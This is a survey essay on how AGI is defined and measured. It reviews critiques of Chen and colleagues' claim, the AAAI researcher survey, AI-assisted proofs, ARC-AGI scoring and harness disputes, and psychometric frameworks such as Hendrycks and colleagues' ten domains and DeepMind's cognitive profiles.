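The philosopher Edward Feser objects that the essay never says what intelligence is. This is true, and Chen and colleagues deliberately reason from examples such as Einstein, aliens and oracles instead of giving a strict definition. People often manage without definitions, and doctors could tell the living from the dead long before biologists tried to define life. However, examples work best for cases that resemble them. A language model that can solve olympiad problems but can't remember yesterday's conversation is unlike both a person and a calculator, so the examples don't settle whether it has general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question is more troublesome than the answer, and criticises Chen and colleagues for moving from general intelligence to "AGI", a term with many other meanings.

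In a revised version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Meltem and Nevzat Subasioglu (2025) challenge the evidence, arguing that a series of tests is only as valid as the tests in it. If an olympiad problem and a law exam don't measure general intelligence separately, we can't assume that they do so together. They also distinguish what someone knows from the capacity to learn it. A competent adult who has never studied chemistry will fail a chemistry exam, but nobody will call that person unintelligent. An AI system's score depends on both its capacity to learn and its exposure to the material, and outsiders can't separate the two because they don't know what the training data contained.

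More tests can still help. If each test has a different flaw, the flaws are unlikely to favour the same system every time, so good results on all the tests are better evidence than a good result on one. The danger is that all the tests share a flaw, such as using questions the system has already seen. Subasioglu and Subasioglu would rather judge how a system is organised, for instance whether it can revise one piece of knowledge without retraining.

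Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then use those signs as proof of thought. This is a good objection to conversation tests, since developers train chatbots to sound thoughtful, but a weak one to tests whose results can be checked independently. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can, because we can check whether the code runs.

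Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a reply, also in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the meaning of AGI, which used to require flexible, reliable competence in new situations. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

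Chen and colleagues can accept that the models reach their verdicts differently, since they themselves call machine intelligence "alien". The unwarranted confidence is harder for them to accept, because it is a fault in behaviour, which they chose as their evidence. They answer a similar complaint about false statements by noting that people also confidently assert false memories. That reply is fair if the models' errors are about as common and as serious as human ones, which researchers would have to measure.

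### The AAAI survey

Some accounts of the essay contrast it with a survey in which 76 percent of researchers seemed to disagree. ZDNet Korea, for example, summarizes the result in a heading as three out of four experts thinking AI is still far off. The survey accompanied the AAAI panel's 2025 report and had 475 participants. Respondents judged how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

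The question was about a method of reaching AGI, not whether AGI exists. Most respondents probably thought AGI was still to come, or they would have found the question odd. But they used their own definitions of AGI, and someone who thinks it must be superhuman could answer "very unlikely" and still agree with Chen and colleagues about what the models can do. The 76 percent may also come from fewer than 475 people, because participants chose which topics to answer questions on. AAAI notes that only 31 percent chose embodied AI.

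The survey is also old by the standards of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events among the weaknesses the panel named. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. Prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever still think human-level AI will need new ideas.

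### The Einstein test

Ben Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did only what he could have done himself, but faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for such a spark. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports that he would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis would call it AGI.

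The test has a big advantage over exams because the answer can't be in the training data if the cutoff is enforced properly. Physicists could also check the result against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew in 1911 shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for the difference. The machine would still have a good start, since Einstein had by then published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. There is also much less text from before 1911 than on the modern internet, so a system could fail for lack of training material.

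Passing the Einstein test is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. Almost no physicist alive in 1911 would have passed, though all of them were generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues would put the test in their superhuman tier and say that general intelligence doesn't require passing it. A system that passed would have shown extraordinary creativity in physics, but it might still be unable to run an office. Hassabis himself defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, and one discovery could not show that a system has them all.

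### The Riemann hypothesis and the superhuman tier

When the essay appeared, the best evidence of original work by AI was a handful of solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a passage quoted on Leiter Reports, the researchers behind some of these solutions warned that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed such results as fast recombination of existing techniques, and noted that some Erdős problems had stayed open only because few people had heard of them.

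Obscurity cannot explain two results from later in the year. In September OpenAI reported a proof for the existence and smoothness problem of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. In November, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had gone unproved since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification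 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Riemann proof alone gives AI a good claim to have reached the superhuman tier in mathematics, which in February Chen and colleagues did not claim it had done. The AI also could not have learned the proofs from its training data, because they did not yet exist. The results don't show whether the proofs contain new ideas or combine old ones with great skill, because checking each step by computer does not measure originality. But a critic who dismisses recombination, even when it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, should explain what human mathematicians do differently.

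The tier also requires beating the best experts in several fields, and mathematics suits machines unusually well because a system working in Lean can check whether each step of a proof is correct. A doctor, a judge or a manager rarely gets such quick and reliable feedback. People also posed the problem for Claude, whereas Einstein had to work out what the problem was as well as solve it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

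Combining the achievements of different systems is also a problem, because general intelligence is supposed to belong to a single system. AGI Society points out that Astra did not find the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is evidence about OpenAI's research and not directly about Astra. Any argument that combines the Riemann proof from one company's model with a Turing-test pass from another's has the same problem. The proofs also don't answer Bach's complaint about learning, since they show what a system could do after its training and not how much training it needed.

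## ARC-AGI and the measurement of learning

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks meant to measure how efficiently an AI system learns, rather than what it can do after training. It originated in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. Chollet argued that most tests of AI measure skill at particular tasks, and that developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or hand-written rules.

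### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and its experience. His full formula is long, but at its core is a ratio, which he averages over many tasks:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew, or had built into it, before it started the task. Experience is what it has seen of the task since then. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond those priors and that experience. Suppose two people reach the same standard in Spanish after 200 hours of lessons, but one of them grew up speaking Italian. By this definition, the other has shown more intelligence because she started with less relevant knowledge. Chen and colleagues' two equally good chess masters, one of whom studied for a year and the other for ten, would also get different scores.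 According to The Decoder, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known earlier formula comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

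Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, which may be a person, a program or anything else that acts.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
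- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its expected rewards over all environments after weighting.

The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

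Nobody can compute this score, because no general method can find K. To prove that a program is the shortest, researchers would have to check that no shorter program does the same job. Some of the shorter programs may run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always tell which ones will stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Researchers can approximate the score with a sample of environments, but the result then depends on which ones they choose and on the programming language they use to measure length.

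Legg and Hutter's formula partly rewards fast learning, since a slow learner collects less reward while it learns. But an agent's score doesn't depend on where its ability came from. An agent programmed with good strategies for thousands of simple environments would get full credit for them, whereas Chollet would count them as priors and lower its score. Chollet also considers only the kinds of tasks that humans can do, because he doubts that intelligence in every possible world is a useful idea. His formula is no easier to compute, since it also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which it uses to measure priors and experience. A benchmark can only approximate it, by using tasks that need little prior knowledge and allow little practice.

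### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1, released with the 2019 paper, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. A few examples show how one grid turns into another, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so Chollet expected the test to resist memorisation, however much data a model had trained on. It did so for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reposted. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules and need more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve them, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. At the end of 2025 the best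 commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent, according to ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up in 2024 to run the benchmarks. By July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The foundation doubts that these gains came from better reasoning alone. Its technical report on the third benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a model can generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC-AGI uses these numbers for those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour numbering. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data in training, although it doesn't show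 how much this raised its score.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few controls, which may include five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. An AI system is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit a move. It tries to work out the rest by taking actions and looking at how the grid changes. Nothing moves unless the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough for the player to learn the controls, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

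The designers tried to minimise the prior knowledge needed to play. The games rely on basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist when they move and can bump into each other. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55 and keeps the rest for its competition.

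To measure human performance, ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen, with one attempt at each. About ten people tried each game, and a game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If the number of those players is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts.

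ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the AI system with this baseline. If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the number of actions the system took, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 1.15.

An unfinished level scores zero. The square penalises systems that find the answer by trying everything. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. Each game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished. The total score is the average over all games.

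Suppose five people complete the fourth level of a six-level game, in 30, 36, 40, 52 and 90 actions. The baseline is 40. An AI system that takes 50 actions scores (40/50)<sup>2</sup>, or 64 percent. The level has a weight of 4 out of a total of 21, so it contributes 0.64 × 4/21, or about 12 points out of 100, to the game score. With 80 actions the system would score only 25 percent on the level, and with 20 it would score 115 percent, the maximum. By the same rule, the person who took 90 actions would score about 20 percent despite completing the level.

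### How well people do

When ARC Prize says, as it often does, that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42 percent) completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on those games.

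The headline result at launch was that humans could solve everything while the best AI scored below 1 percent. The human figure counted games that at least one person had finished, while the AI figure measured squared efficiency. On an internet forum, momom2 called the comparison "basically p-hacking" (choosing an analysis to get the result one wants) and described the score as close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an AI matches the best human. The p-hacking complaint is fair, but a human figure of 48 percent would still have shown a very large gap. The yes-or-no description goes too far, since a system that takes a quarter more actions than the baseline still gets 64 percent.

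The baseline was originally stricter, set at the second-best player's count with no credit for beating it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize switched to the median because one lucky early choice could make a baseline almost impossible to match. The foundation says that this change and the new maximum of 115 percent together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they can't explain the later change in scores.

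### GPT-6 Astra's result

In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. With the standard harness, Astra could carry notes from one move to the next, but not the private reasoning behind each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, kept that reasoning and condensed conversations that became too long, which is called compaction. The table shows the results at each level of reasoning effort.

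| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games, but acknowledges that they did not. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

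Astra's notes are relevant to the earlier dispute over world models. For each game, Astra invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next, as in "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs to plan a route through a maze and predict guards' movements, and another to check its predictions against the game. These notes and programs are better evidence of a usable internal model than knowing that a dropped glass breaks, because the rules were new and Astra had to discover them.

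Astra was efficient in moves but expensive to run. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The technical report calls the choice to count only actions an "opinionated decision". The choice is reasonable for measuring learning, because a system that does a lot of computation on a few observations has still learned from little experience. But an employer choosing between Astra and a person would also consider the cost.

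### Which score counts

ARC Prize originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because developers can build their own understanding of the games into the software. Researchers at Duke University had written one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0 percent with or without it. ARC Prize later made the same point with its own "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3 percent on the public games, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. High scores achieved this way are therefore weak evidence of the model's own ability.

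OpenAI made a different complaint in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. Neither change gave the model any information about the games. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

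The main argument for using the 62.7 percent score is that it can be compared with other models' scores. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 percent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize also argues that the standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve the games, and that a future AGI should manage with it. A model that knows it will forget its reasoning could write better notes.

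The argument for 99.9 percent is that the human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, and would probably have done much worse if they hadn't. The score is supposed to compare AI systems with these people, so it makes little sense to deny the systems a memory that the people had. TNW notes that the Provider Adapter relies on documented features available to any OpenAI customer, so it is closer to the product that people use than the standard harness is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, however, describes the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use.

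The 99.9 percent figure is better for comparing Astra with people, because ARC Prize originally objected to software that contains human solutions, and ordinary memory is not a solution. The lower figure, 62.7 percent, is better for comparing Astra with earlier models, and it also shows how much Astra depends on continuity from one move to the next. But treating it as the model's true intelligence and the rest as a trick would be as misleading as judging a person's intelligence only by how well they play with amnesia and a notebook.

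It is less clear why the Provider Adapter helps so much. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result with the standard harness. If the model did little private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had little of it to keep, so compaction or some other difference may have mattered more. ARC Prize did not publish a run that tested the two features separately.

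### Later models

Astra soon lost its lead. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent. The table does not list the harness used for each score, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the one from the Provider Adapter. About eight months after its release, the benchmark can therefore no longer rank the best models.

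ARC-AGI-3 still separates them from many others. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on those of ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the puzzles is evidently not enough for the games. Some of this gap could come from the harness, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first partly because of its memory settings.

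### Learning before the test

ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet's definition requires. It counts a system's experience within a game move by move, but not its experience before the game starts. A model that had practised on a million similar games would start with a large advantage, which would show up in its score as efficient learning. ARC Prize tries to limit this problem by testing on private games that differ from the public ones. No published evidence shows that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of the benchmark, but outsiders can't rule it out, and the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks give some reason to worry.

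Astra's result shows that it can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind from fewer moves than a typical successful player needs, which contradicts the claim that language models can only repeat familiar solutions. The result does not resolve Bach's objection that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first. People also bring years of experience to a new game, but they have read far less text.

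### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

ARC Prize says Astra is not proven to be AGI, even though it has beaten the benchmark. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the benchmark's games cover only a few such skills. Their rules are fixed, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. In most jobs, people also have to decide what is worth doing, and may wait months to find out whether they were right. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore show that a system lacks an ability many people have, but it can't rule out that the system lacks other abilities the games don't test.

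The logic is sound, but ARC Prize did not always present the benchmark so modestly. Semafor reported the foundation's claim at launch under the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. When ARC Prize released its data on human players, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If the gap between people and machines was the proof that AGI had not arrived, that proof disappeared when Astra closed the gap. Knoop then said only that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which is a weaker claim.

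On the other hand, ARC Prize was already cautious before models beat its benchmark. The technical report, written in the spring when every leading model scored below 1 percent, described the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that would require new versions of the benchmark. But unless somebody says when the series should end, it can keep showing that AGI is absent and never show that it is present.

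Chollet suggested an end point in December 2024, when he announced o3's score. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, likewise describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI". This rule is principled because it requires machines to do only what people can do. ARC-AGI-3 mostly followed it, although "easy" overstates how well people did on games that they finished in fewer than half of their attempts.

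The next version of ARC-AGI may be harder to defend. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better at improving itself. Few of the people tested in San Francisco could make an original discovery on demand. If ARC Prize treats failure on such a test as evidence that AGI has not been achieved, it will have moved the goalposts by Chollet's own rule. If it finds another set of tasks that ordinary people can learn in twenty minutes and the best models cannot, it will have justified its refusal to call Astra AGI.

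## Scoring AI against human cognitive abilities

ARC-AGI focuses on one ability, learning something new. Psychologists usually assess people by testing many abilities, such as vocabulary, memory and mental arithmetic, and comparing the results with other people's. Several groups of AI researchers have tried to measure progress towards AGI in a similar way.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind took an early step with a grid that placed the chatbots of 2023 at "Emerging AGI". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) developed the grid from a review of nine earlier definitions of AGI. A general system earns a grade by reaching that level on most non-physical tasks. The grades above "Emerging" are relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of these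 adults, an "Expert" the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Narrow systems get the same grades, with Deep Blue, for example, rated an Exceptional narrow AI.

Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI", and that no public system had reached it. In September 2023, the leading chatbots could write short essays and simple code at the "Competent" level, but were still "Emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy.

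Under the grid, a system must do well at "most" tasks, but there is no standard set of tasks, so the result depends heavily on which ones are chosen. For example, a calculator would appear general on a list of fifty kinds of arithmetic and one kind of conversation.

### The ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a psychological theory that most of the major individual intelligence tests now follow.

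CHC theory is based on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads are usually also good at finding their way through mazes, psychologists may infer an underlying visual ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) refers to a list of 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical ones because they wanted to measure thinking rather than sensing. Their test has ten domains worth ten points each, and they count a score of 100 as AGI.

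| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
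| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond to a signal as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of GPT-5's improvement came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Most of the rest came from mathematics and reasoning.

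Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the user has to explain everything again in each conversation. Developers can partly hide the problem by giving a model a very long context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, and putting the whole history of a project into it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They regard this one as expensive and expect it to fail on work that takes weeks. Web search is another, since it can cover for a model's tendency to make things up. Both models got zero out of four for avoiding this, in a part of the retrieval domain with questions such as how Napoleon won his South African campaign. (He never fought one.)

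### What a score of 100 means

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the definition highly for naming a precise reference group, the well-educated adult, but the scoring is less precise. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 points means mastery of everything tested, not having a degree. Their sample questions include the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Plenty of graduates could answer neither, and many have forgotten calculus. A model could therefore score well below 100 and still outscore most well-educated adults.

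The grading also leaves room for judgement. The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model on those tasks with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that psychologists developed CHC theory independently of any judgement about AI, whereas the people scoring AI chose how to adapt the tests and weight the results. For instance, equal weights make speed count as much as reasoning, and GPT-4 earned three points for speed and none for reasoning.

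### Scores for newer models

In August 2026 the project's page, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, also relies on the original scores. This is a serious gap, because GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, which would probably earn some of the points it missed. GPT-5 scored zero for "adaptation", which means inferring a hidden rule from feedback, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that newer models can do this. But adaptation is worth only one point, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model remembers anything the next day.

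Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50 percent chance that a model will reach 95 points by the end of 2028 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He makes this forecast in a note on Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, and adds that the latest models have made him more confident. A model that scores 95 can lose only five points, so it would need at least half of the ten points for memory storage. According to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI is coming in 2028"), memory storage is the only domain thought to need a research breakthrough. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to solve most of the remaining problems.

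### Adding up the domains

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead, because a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well.

Suppose that one system scores 54 percent in every domain, while another scores 60 percent in nine and zero in the tenth. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is the same for both:

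(10 × 54) / 10 = 54  
(9 × 60 + 0) / 10 = 54

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(54<sup>10</sup>)<sup>1/10</sup> = 54  
(60<sup>9</sup> × 0)<sup>1/10</sup> = 0

The arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, whereas the geometric mean is zero if any domain scores zero. The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. Raising the uneven system's worst score from 0 to 1 percent would lift its geometric mean from 0 to about 40.

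Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, because a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. Fourati's measure uses a family of averages that includes both of these:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores in the *n* domains, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati averages the result over every *p* from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single value.

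Fourati used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58 percent. GPT-5's result is 58 percent at *p* = 1 and falls to 50 percent at *p* = 0.5, 16 percent at *p* = 0 and almost zero at *p* = −0.5. Its overall average is 24 percent, compared with 7 percent for GPT-4.

The 24 percent is sensitive to small changes in a very low score. The harmonic mean involves dividing by each score, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. If GPT-5 had scored 1 percent for memory storage instead of 0, the same calculation would give it about 36 percent overall. Such a tiny improvement in memory seems unlikely to bring a machine so much closer to AGI.

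Fourati also supports the lower figure by comparing it with other benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of the model, scored about 18 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This proves little, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are on different scales. By July 2026, a model had scored 90 percent on the same puzzles, but that score alone doesn't show that it was 90 percent of the way to AGI.

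A more basic objection is that not every weakness is a bottleneck. Someone who has been deaf from birth may score close to zero for auditory processing, which would sharply lower her geometric mean but give no reason to doubt her general intelligence. Fourati's argument is stronger for memory storage, because an assistant that forgets its training every evening can't learn a job. The right penalty for a missing ability depends on what the ability is for, which no general formula for averages can take into account.

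### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

DeepMind's next attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties and avoids a single total score. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and suppressing an impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

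They propose to measure these faculties in three stages:

1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, in case a system is merely good at multiple choice.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools.
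3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its profile.

The human sample is the main improvement on Hendrycks and colleagues' method. It bases the comparison on actual people, who have gaps in chemistry and calculus, instead of an imagined well-educated adult.

Even so, "human level" remains hard to define. One milestone is a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (1/2<sup>10</sup>) would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half. A system could miss this milestone and still have a better all-round profile than most people in the sample.

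The two approaches also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They don't mind how a system remembers, so a chatbot that saves notes after each conversation could do well on their memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues might dismiss the notes as a contortion. Burnell and colleagues' approach seems fairer for judging what a system can do, since people keep diaries too. But it makes some tests meaningless. A history quiz no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. Giving the human participants a search engine would make the comparison fair, but the quiz would then test searching.

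### Results so far

Burnell and colleagues' paper profiles three invented systems and no real ones. They found too few good tests, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good ones were public. In the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to help fill the gaps through a competition on Kaggle, a data science contest website. The competition covered those four faculties and executive functions, with $200,000 in prizes and results due on 1 June. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry, a benchmark for executive functions.

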